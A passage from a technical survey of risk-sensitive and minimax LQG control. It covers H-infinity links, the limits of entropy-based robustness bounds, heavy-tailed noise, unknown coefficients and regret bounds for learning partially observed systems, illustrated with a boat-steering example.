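The protection covers every model error that adds $\Delta z_k$ to the process noise, where $\Delta$ is a matrix with spectral norm at most 1. For each $\mu$, the problem is still an LEQG problem, with the weights raised to $Q + E_1^\top E_1/\mu$ and $R + E_2^\top E_2/\mu$.

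Petersen's numerical example has two state variables, and the controller measures only a noisy combination of them. Without control, the state grows by about 10% per step. He sets $z_k = 0.5u_k$, so the control's effect may be between half and one and a half times its effect in the model. Over 500 steps the search gives $\mu = 0.85$. The ordinary LQG controller performs slightly better when the model is exact, but the minimax controller is much better over the whole range of control effectiveness.

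The method also has continuous-time versions. *Minimax LQG control of stochastic partially observed uncertain systems* treats an infinite horizon and obtains the controller from two algebraic Riccati equations. Ugrinovskii and Petersen (2005), in *Minimax LQG Control for Uncertain Systems with a Normalised Coprime Factor Uncertainty*, extend the method to errors that affect the numerator and denominator of a system's transfer function separately, which the earlier constraint described less well. Their controller guarantees an upper bound on the minimax cost for these errors. They call describing the uncertainty set a major design step and note that performance depends largely on how well the set fits the physical system.

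### The link with worst-case gain

H-infinity control, a branch of robust control, does not use probabilities. It is based on how much a closed-loop system, meaning the system together with its controller, can amplify a disturbance. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies and all combinations of disturbances. Here, the disturbances are the process and measurement noises, scaled to unit variance, and the output is a vector $z$ with $|z|^2 = x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$.

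Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, connected this norm with the exponential criterion. For a linear system with constant coefficients and a fixed linear controller, let $T(\theta)$ be the matrix that maps a disturbance of frequency $\theta$ to the output. On a long run the stress is a separate quadratic function of the noise at each frequency, so the Gaussian integral splits into a product, and the criterion per step is

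$$-\frac{1}{4\pi\mu}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log\det\left(I - \mu\,T(\theta)^*T(\theta)\right)d\theta.$$

This formula requires every amplification factor to be below $1/\sqrt\mu$. If a disturbance at some frequency is amplified more than that, it adds more to the cost than the formula subtracts for its improbability, and the average of the exponential grows faster than any fixed rate. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) restates the condition for a directly observed state, where the criterion is finite for exactly the stabilising controllers whose H-infinity norm is below $1/\sqrt\mu$.

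Many controllers usually satisfy the condition. *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (Glover and Doyle, 1988) describes all of them using two algebraic Riccati equations, each with the same dimension as the state. Up to sign and scale, the integral above is what control theorists call the entropy of the closed loop, which is different from relative entropy. The risk-sensitive optimum has the greatest entropy of all the controllers that satisfy the bound. As $\mu$ tends to zero, the bound disappears and the integral becomes the average cost.

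The boat's LQG controller has a norm of 2.62, and its criterion was infinite on long voyages above the limit of $1/2.62^2 \approx 0.146$. No controller can bring the norm below 1.80, which corresponds to the breakdown at $1/1.80^2 \approx 0.31$.

By the small gain theorem, the bound also protects against unmodelled dynamics. Zhang and colleagues explain that one can connect any stable system with gain below $\sqrt\mu$ from the output back to the disturbance without destabilising the loop. Suppose the banks attract the boat, moving it outward at each step by a fraction of its current offset. The controller for $\mu = 0.2$ is guaranteed to remain stable for fractions up to 0.45, and in this example it remains stable up to 0.64. The LQG controller's norm guarantees stability up to 0.38, and the controller becomes unstable at 0.45. The LQG design criterion does not ensure a large margin.

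Zhang and colleagues prove that the criterion need not go to infinity as a controller approaches the boundary of the safe set, where the guarantee holds. In the scalar example above, it is 0.5 at $\mu = 1$ and infinite for any larger $\mu$. An algorithm that improves a controller by small steps can therefore lower the criterion and still step outside the safe set. They analyse three algorithms for a visible state and prove that two of them, natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton, never leave the set with suitable step sizes.

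### Errors that the budget cannot cover

Relative entropy is infinite when events that have probability zero under the model can occur under the true law, and the bound then gives no protection. Even a small modelling error can cause this. Suppose the boat's state includes its sideways speed, and the model puts noise on the speed only, with each new position equal to the old one plus the speed. If the current also shifts the position directly by one centimetre per step, the position equation no longer holds exactly, and the relative entropy is infinite. To keep it finite, the designer has to add noise to the position equation, and the variance of this noise determines how much a one-centimetre shift adds to the relative entropy.

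In continuous time the same problem affects the size of the noise. Doubling the variance adds 0.153 to the entropy at each step, however short the step, so the total grows without limit as the time steps get finer. Dupuis and colleagues point out that their bound therefore covers errors in the drift only. They propose a design model whose noise level jumps at random between two values. A system that always has the higher level is then possible under the model, and its entropy per unit of time is the rate $\eta$ at which the model leaves that level. The bound rises by $\eta/\mu$ per unit of time (the paper prints this increase as 1). But the design model is no longer Gaussian, so Whittle's recursions do not solve it.

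The bound depends on a covered error only through its entropy, however much harm the error does. A steady current of one metre per step and a steady receiver error of one metre both have entropy ½ per step, so the bound is the same for both. Under the LQG controller, the current adds 3 to the boat's average cost per step and the receiver error adds 0.5.

The guarantee also concerns performance under a fixed policy, which limits the damage from a modelling error but never corrects the model. With the one-metre current, the controller for $\mu = 0.2$ incurs a cost of 3.00 per step throughout the voyage. A helmsman who had worked out the drift and steered against it would incur 1.62.

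Finally, the bound turns a risk-sensitive criterion under the model into an ordinary average under the truth, so a user who is risk-averse for its own sake gets less than they may want. *Robust bounds on risk sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (2015) extends the duality to bound the exponential criterion itself. One such bound follows from Hölder's inequality. If $0 < \beta < \mu$, then

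$$\tilde\rho_\beta(C) \le \rho_\mu(C) + \frac1\mu D_\alpha(\tilde P\|P), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu}{\mu-\beta},$$

where $\tilde\rho_\beta$ is the criterion under the true law and $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\alpha$ goes to 1 and the original bound returns. In the first Gaussian example, with the true mean at 2, $\beta = 0.25$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the right side is 3.69 and the true value is 3.24. The designer has to be more averse to risk under the model than they want to be in reality.

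### What an ordinary controller already guarantees

A controller that minimises average cost also has some protection against a wrong model. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) bounds how far its cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true system when both the dynamics and the sensor differ from the model. The entropy bound instead limits the cost itself.

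They first compare the two models' filters. Given the present conditional distribution of the state and a control, each model assigns probabilities to the possible next conditional distributions. The distance between these two assignments is at most twice the sum of the total variation distances between the transition laws and between the sensor laws. Total variation distance here ranges from 0 to 2, reaching 2 when the two laws share no outcomes.

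If the sensor's law changes smoothly with the state, the transition laws need to be close only in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one law into the other. This condition covers two noise-free models that place the boat one centimetre apart, because their Wasserstein distance is one centimetre even though their relative entropy is infinite and their total variation distance is the greatest possible. It also covers models that round the state to a finite grid, for which Demirci and colleagues obtain errors that shrink in proportion to the grid spacing.

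The sensor term cannot be relaxed in this way. Suppose one sensor always reads 0, and another reads $+\delta$ when the boat is on the right and $-\delta$ when it is on the left. However small $\delta$ is, the second sensor reveals the side exactly, while the first reveals nothing. Demirci and colleagues prove by counterexample that total variation is necessary for the sensor term.

Loss bounds for an approximate model cover two situations. In policy transfer, the controller runs the correct filter but uses a policy designed for the approximate model. Under misspecification the filter is wrong too, so errors also enter through the beliefs. Misspecification is the realistic situation, and the one in which a minimax LQG controller operates. The bounds in both situations require a bounded state space, a bounded cost that changes smoothly with the state, and filters that do not depend too strongly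 on their starting point. These conditions exclude the linear problem with unbounded offsets and quadratic cost.

Where both theories apply, they give the same rate at which the harm shrinks with the model error. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2D}$, so a loss proportional to total variation is at most of order $\sqrt D$, the same order as the extra cost in the minimax problem with a small budget. When the model error is small, the ordinary controller is therefore close to the best one. This agrees with the first rows of the table of budgets, where the minimax correction improves the worst case by 0.001 at $d = 0.01$ and by 0.31 at $d = 2$.

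## Why the model was known and the noise Gaussian

The entropy bound limits the damage from a wrong model, but the designer still has to start from some model, and the theory nearly always assumes one with known coefficients and Gaussian noise. This is partly for convenience and partly because the exponential criterion is far more sensitive to heavy tails and unknown coefficients than average cost is.

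### What "Gaussian" covers

Whittle's problem combines Gaussian noise with linear dynamics and quadratic cost. The matrix recursions depend on all three to keep the controller's weight on each state Gaussian.

James and colleagues assume much less. Their noise is additive and Gaussian, but the dynamics and the sensor can be nonlinear, so the state usually stops being Gaussian after one step. Their exact solution would work with any positive noise density. The Gaussian assumption matters in the small-noise limit, where it makes the penalty on nature's disturbances quadratic.

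Finite chains need no Gaussian assumption at all. Baras and James work with tables of probabilities, and any table will do.

Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, write instead that the 1994 paper "required" independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) Gaussian laws for states and readings, and they present their own finite-state version as a generalisation. The noises in the 1994 paper are i.i.d. Gaussian and the initial state is Gaussian, but the states are not i.i.d. Gaussian, since each is centred on a nonlinear function of the one before. "Required" is also too strong for the recursion, which is the part that Zhang, Chen and Huang build on. They do add a proof for finite chains that works with any positive reference law for the readings, where earlier authors had used the uniform law.

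### Noise with heavy tails

Suppose the current that pushes the boat follows a Laplace law, whose density falls like $e^{-|w|/b}$ for some scale $b$. The last push comes after the last correction, so the final offset is $z + w$, where the helmsman can influence $z$ but not $w$. The average of $\exp(\tfrac\mu2(z+w)^2)$ is an integral whose exponent contains $\tfrac\mu2 w^2 - |w|/b$, which grows without limit as $|w|$ increases. The criterion is therefore infinite for every positive $\mu$ under every policy, however small $b$ is. Average cost does not have this problem, because the Laplace law has finite variance.

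For a density that falls like $e^{-|w|^p}$, the criterion is infinite for every positive $\mu$ if $p < 2$, and finite for every $\mu$ over a finite horizon if $p > 2$. Only the Gaussian case, $p = 2$, has a threshold value of $\mu$. The breakdown point, which is so important in the linear theory, therefore results from combining quadratic cost with Gaussian tails.

Heavy tails in the receiver's error do less harm, because the helmsman decides how to respond to a reading. If he ignored the receiver, its error would not affect the cost. Under a linear policy, however, an error of $v$ metres would cause a correction proportional to $v$, and the exponential of the effort cost would have an infinite average. With Laplace errors, the best controller that uses the receiver must therefore limit its response to extreme readings, which makes Whittle's linear controller unsuitable.

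Light tails keep the criterion finite but spoil the formulas. Let the current push the boat exactly one metre left or right with equal probability, and let the future cost be $\tfrac12\Pi x^2$. Averaging over the push gives

$$\frac1\mu\log E\exp\left(\tfrac\mu2\Pi(z+w)^2\right) = \tfrac12\Pi(z^2+1) + \frac1\mu\log\cosh(\mu\Pi z),$$

which is close to a quadratic near $z = 0$ and has an added term proportional to $|z|$ far away. With $\Pi = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and one correction left, the best correction is 60% of the offset near the centreline and 55% at ten metres. Gaussian noise of the same variance gives 67% at every distance, and LQG gives 50%.

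Capping the cost makes the criterion finite again, but its value then depends on the cap even more than in the earlier Gaussian example. For a Laplace variable with mean 0 and variance 1, a cost of $x^2/2$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the criterion is 22 if the cap is 50 and 144 if the cap is 200. The expected cost is about 0.5 in both cases. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the criterion is 0.69 and neither cap visibly changes it.

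### A structure that closes without Gaussian noise

A less arbitrary solution is a cost that grows more slowly. In *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones*, Al Ahdab and Leth (2026) study systems whose state stays in a cone, such as the set of vectors with no negative entries, and whose cost is linear in the state. They look for problems in which one step of dynamic programming turns a linear function of the state into another linear function plus a constant. Such a problem reduces to a recursion for the function's coefficients, much as Jacobson's problem reduces to a recursion for a matrix.

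One of their examples can describe a computer centre. Let $x$ be the number of jobs in a period. They all finish within the period and generate a Poisson number of new jobs with mean $cx$, or $c$ per job. Another $b$ jobs are scheduled for the next period, and the controller adds $u$ jobs, or cancels some if $u$ is negative. The cost of a period is $sx + \tfrac12ru^2$.

The recursion closes because of a property of the Poisson law. If $w$ is Poisson with mean $m$, then

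$$\frac1\mu\log E\,e^{\mu\lambda w} = m\,\frac{e^{\mu\lambda}-1}{\mu},$$

which is linear in $m$, and $m$ is linear in $x$. The minimum cost from any point is therefore $\lambda x$ plus a constant, and going back one step replaces $\lambda$ by $s + c\,(e^{\mu\lambda}-1)/\mu$.

With $s = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the long-run cost per job is 0.2 for a risk-neutral controller and 0.228 at $\mu = 1$. The equation for this cost has a second solution at $\mu = 1$, about 1.096, but Al Ahdab and Leth prove that the smallest solution is the correct one. Above $\mu \approx 1.93$ there is no solution, and the cost per job grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. The criterion is still finite over any finite horizon because the Poisson distribution has lighter tails than an exponential.

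The same paper treats inverse-Gaussian noise, which has exponential tails. With this noise, the criterion can become infinite within a single step, when $\mu$ times the cost of a disturbance exceeds the tail's rate of decay. A linear cost with exponential tails therefore behaves like a quadratic cost with Gaussian tails. Al Ahdab and Leth also recover the LEQG problem by taking the matrix $xx^\top$ as the state, because a quadratic cost is linear in that matrix.

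When the disturbance enters the dynamics and the cost linearly, the risk-averse problem is equivalent to a deterministic game. The opponent chooses the disturbance $d$ and incurs a penalty $I(d)/\mu$, where $I$ is the rate function of the noise law. This equivalence is exact at any noise level, whereas in the nonlinear theory it appeared only in the small-noise limit.

All of this assumes that the controller sees the state, but the computer-centre example doesn't need that assumption. The best control is the larger of $-\lambda/r$ and $-b$, with $\lambda$ taken at the next step. It does not depend on the number of jobs, so a controller that cannot count them can apply the same rule, which is therefore also optimal when the state is hidden.

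In other examples in the paper, the limits on the control depend on the state, which the controller has to know. The information state then does not stay in a simple family. Multiplying a Poisson law by $e^{\mu s x}$ gives another Poisson law with a larger mean. But if the number of jobs is Poisson and each job generates a Poisson number of new ones, the next total is no longer Poisson. The backward recursion preserves the structure but the forward recursion does not, so the structure does not give a second solved case of the hidden-state problem in general.

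### What happens when a coefficient is unknown

The information-state recursion uses the sensor and transition laws at every step, and the backward recursion uses them again to compute how the information state will respond to future readings.

For an unknown coefficient, the natural remedy is to treat it as part of the hidden state. Suppose the channel either pushes the boat outward or draws it back, so that

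$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + u_k + w_k,$$

where the helmsman knows that the boat starts one metre off the centreline but does not know $a$. He gives $a$ a Gaussian prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. It is a hidden variable that never changes, and the general theory covers it formally.

After one step, the offset is $a + u_0 + w_0$. This is Gaussian, and the criterion is finite for small $\mu$. After two steps it is

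$$x_2 = a^2 + a\,(u_0 + w_0) + u_1 + w_1.$$

The square of $x_2$ grows like $a^4$, while the logarithm of the prior density falls only like $a^2$. The helmsman can cancel the large term through $u_1$, but $u_1^2$ then grows just as fast. For any choice of $u_1$, $\tfrac12u_1^2 + \tfrac12x_2^2$ is at least a quarter of the square of the offset without the correction. The average of the exponential is therefore infinite for every positive $\mu$ and every policy. If the starting offset is Gaussian, one step is enough to make the average infinite, because the product of two independent Gaussian variables already has tails that are too heavy.

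The infinity comes from implausible values of $a$. At $\mu = 0.2$, the cost outweighs the improbability only when $a$ exceeds about 31, which is 300 standard deviations from the mean. A program that integrated over $a$ between 0.5 and 1.5 would return a sensible finite number, with no sign that the full integral is infinite. The finite number is more useful, but it is the solution to a different problem, in which $a$ has known limits.

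How much harm an unknown quantity does depends on where it enters:

- If the unknown is the boat's response to the rudder, so that $x_{k+1} = x_k + \beta u_k + w_k$, the helmsman knows what multiplies it. The pair $(x,\beta)$ then follows a linear system with known coefficients, and the information state stays Gaussian. The criterion is finite for small $\mu$ if he limits his corrections. But the covariance now depends on the controls, so steering has a dual effect and the backward half is no longer a matrix recursion.
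- If the unknown is the variance of the current, any prior without an upper limit makes the criterion infinite for every positive $\mu$. For a given variance $s$, the average of $\exp(\tfrac\mu2w^2)$ is infinite as soon as $\mu s \ge 1$, and the prior gives such values some probability.

A prior over a finite list of candidate values avoids these infinities, provided that one policy keeps the criterion finite for every candidate. The information state for unknown $a$ is then a sum of Gaussians, one for each candidate, as it was for the current of unknown direction. The designer can compute the covariances in advance. With two candidates, the controller tracks two means and the ratio of the two weights. A table with 100 values of each has a million entries per step, which is feasible, but with ten candidates there are 19 numbers to track and a table is infeasible.

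### Learning a chain with hidden states

A learning algorithm can act repeatedly in the same unknown system and improve, instead of averaging over possible models. Its performance is usually measured by regret, which is the sum over episodes of the difference between the criterion under the policy it used and the criterion under the best policy for the true model. Regret involves no prior, so the infinities above do not arise in this form, and on a finite chain with bounded costs the difference in each episode is bounded too.

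Zhang, Chen and Huang gave the first regret bound for the exponential criterion with hidden states. Their system has finitely many states, controls and readings. The transition and reading probabilities are unknown and may change from step to step. They maximise reward, so their risk parameter is $-\mu$.

Learning a general system of this kind is intractable, so Zhang, Chen and Huang use the hindsight protocol, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues proposed in 2023. The controller acts on the readings alone during an episode, then learns at the end which hidden states occurred. This would suit a helmsman who steers by a poor receiver and downloads an accurate track after docking. They mention robots trained in simulators and data centre scheduling as examples. The protocol doesn't suit a system whose state nobody ever finds out, such as most economies.

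Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the probabilities by counting past transitions and readings, which is possible because it has seen the states. It uses these estimates to run the information-state recursion forward for every possible record of readings and controls. It then works backward, computing for each record and state the average exponential of the reward still to come. This average is the expected value, given the record, of the function $\nu_k$ in the proof by James and colleagues. The algorithm adds a bonus for rarely visited states so that it overestimates the achievable value, and follows the policy that looks best. If the high estimate was wrong, the episode produces data that correct it.

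The change of measure plays the same role here as in the 1994 paper. Under the reference law, every reading is equally likely whatever the state, so the algorithm can average over future readings without knowing their true probabilities. The unknown model enters only through the weights. The backward recursion depends on the current state only through that state's transition and reading probabilities, which limits how much an error in one state's counts spreads. Without the change of measure, the analysis would need separate visit counts for each record, and the bound would grow with the number of possible records.

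With $N$ steps per episode and $n$ episodes, and with $|X|$ states, $|U|$ controls and $|Y|$ readings, the regret is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac{e^{|\mu|N}-1}{|\mu|N}\; N^{5/2}\,\sqrt{n\,|X|^2\,|U|\,|Y|}$$

times the square root of a logarithm. The regret grows like $\sqrt n$, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

The bound proves that learning is possible but is a poor guide to how long it takes in practice. For two states, two controls, two readings, ten steps and $\mu = 0.1$, the paper's formula without its constant and logarithm gives 47 billion episodes to come within 0.1 of the best value with 90% confidence. Actual learning may be much faster. Computation is a separate obstacle, because the algorithm goes through every possible record. With two controls and two readings, there are about a million records of ten steps and a trillion of twenty.

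Zhang, Chen and Huang state that their bound improves on that of Lee and colleagues in the risk-neutral limit. This holds for the terms that grow slowly with the number of episodes, but the part of the leading term that comes from unknown transitions is larger than in the earlier bound by a factor of $\sqrt{|X|N}$.

No later work seems to extend their result, either by dropping the hindsight protocol or by reducing the computation. The closest recent paper on hidden states, *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026), gives a planning algorithm for a team with a known model and uses the exponential criterion to help the search. In its example, two players win 2 if both choose the first action, win 6 if both choose the second, and lose 10 otherwise. If each starts by choosing the first action nine times in ten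 and they take turns to improve, they settle on the first action and win 2. A risk-seeking player with $\mu$ below about −0.55 gambles on the 6, and the other follows. The algorithm then reduces the risk-seeking to zero, so its final policy is for average reward.

For average reward, learning does not require hindsight if the observation model is known. *Achieving $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}(\sqrt{T})$ Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) proves regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps in that case, up to logarithmic factors.

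### The price of the exponential

The factor $(e^{|\mu|N}-1)/(|\mu|N)$ tends to 1 as $\mu$ goes to zero. It is 1.7 at $|\mu|N = 1$, 29 at 5 and 2,203 at 10. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor, so raising $|\mu|N$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the number of episodes by more than a million. The paper calls its regret polynomial, but at a fixed $\mu$ it is polynomial only in the numbers of states, controls and readings, not in the horizon.

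Some exponential dependence on the size of the costs is unavoidable. Suppose an episode of ten steps costs 10 with probability $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000, and otherwise nothing. The average cost is 0.0005, but at $\mu = 1$ the criterion is 0.69, because the factor $e^{10}$ cancels the small probability. A learner that has not seen the bad event cannot distinguish this system from one in which the criterion is zero, and it needs tens of thousands of episodes to see the event once. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) makes the same point for returns between 0 and $B$, where the exponential of $B$ has to appear if only the range of the distribution is known.

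This example justifies a number of episodes of order $e^{|\mu|N}$, whereas the upper bound grows like $e^{2|\mu|N}$. The regret bounds also differ. Fei and colleagues proved the known lower bound for systems with a visible state in 2020, and it contains $e^{|\mu|N/2}$, whereas the upper bound of Zhang, Chen and Huang contains $e^{|\mu|N}$. Zhang, Chen and Huang say that the two bounds match in their dependence on $|\mu|N$, but at $|\mu|N = 10$ the exponential factors differ by a factor of about 150.

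Recent work on visible states has been narrowing gaps of this kind. Essakine and Vernade (2026) study in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* how many episodes a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy for a finite chain with unknown transitions. They express their lower and upper bounds in terms of a system-dependent quantity $G_{\max}$ instead of the horizon. The horizon can be a poor guide to the difficulty. If a voyage has 100 steps but a cost can arise at only one of them, the exponential cannot exceed $e^{\mu}$ times its smallest value, but a horizon-based bound would allow for $e^{100\mu}$.

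For discounted problems, researchers use a recursive criterion like Hansen and Sargent's, which keeps the risk parameter constant over time. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) bounds the number of samples needed when the learner can ask a simulator for the next state after any state and control. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to the smallest possible number in the same setting. The risk-neutral number has been known since 2013 to be of order $|X||U|/(\varepsilon^2(1-\delta)^3)$ for accuracy $\varepsilon$ and discount factor $\delta$, up to logarithms. The risk-neutral proofs rely on the total being a sum, so they do not carry over to the exponential criterion. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) covers learners that have only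 a fixed set of past data.

### Learning the linear problem

In the linear problem, costs are unbounded, so a single bad policy can make both the criterion and the regret infinite. A learner has to avoid such policies while it is still learning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, gave the first guarantee with a finite number of samples for Jacobson's problem. The state is visible, the noise is Gaussian, the horizon is finite, and the algorithm does not know the matrices. They first write the criterion of any linear controller in closed form. If $P_k$ is the cost matrix of the controller in use and $X_0$ the covariance of the initial state, it is

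$$-\frac{1}{2\mu}\left[\log\det(I-\mu P_0X_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\det(I-\mu P_kW)\right],$$

and its gradient vanishes only at Jacobson's gains.

Averaging $e^{\mu C}$ over trial runs is a poor way to estimate this criterion, because the average can have infinite variance. For the boat with a visible offset, this happens on long voyages under every controller once $\mu$ exceeds 0.25, half the breakdown value. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead use the equivalent game, whose payoff is an ordinary quadratic sum. An inner loop adjusts the opponent's gains to raise the payoff, and an outer loop adjusts the controller's gains to lower it. Both estimate their gradients from trial runs with slightly perturbed gains. The trials require pushing the system in the directions and on the scale of its noise, which is easy in a simulator and hard on a real boat.

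The hard part of the proof is showing that the controller never leaves the set where the criterion is finite. Over an infinite horizon, the criterion need not rise to infinity at the edge of that set, as Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in 2019. Over a finite horizon, the formula above does go to infinity there, but only logarithmically, so it is a weak barrier for an algorithm that uses noisy gradients.

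The 2019 analysis assumed a known model and allowed the distance to the edge to become arbitrarily small. The 2021 proof establishes a fixed margin, which the algorithm needs because its estimates contain errors. The margin also ensures that every controller tried during learning keeps some of the robustness that comes with a finite criterion.

Lleo and Runggaldier study a version of the LEQG problem in which the controller draws its control at random, as learning algorithms do to explore. The optimal average control and the opponent's shift of the noise still come from the stationary point of a quadratic function. They assume the model is known, so they give a solution that a learning algorithm could aim for but no algorithm for learning it.

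When the measurements are noisy and the matrices are unknown, the problem is Whittle's without a known model. Research on this case is well advanced for average cost. *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) classifies families of models by the smallest regret any learner can achieve, which may stay bounded, grow logarithmically, grow as a power of time, or grow linearly. No comparable result seems to exist for the exponential criterion. A learner would have to estimate the matrices from indirect measurements while keeping every trial controller below a breakdown point that depends on those same matrices.
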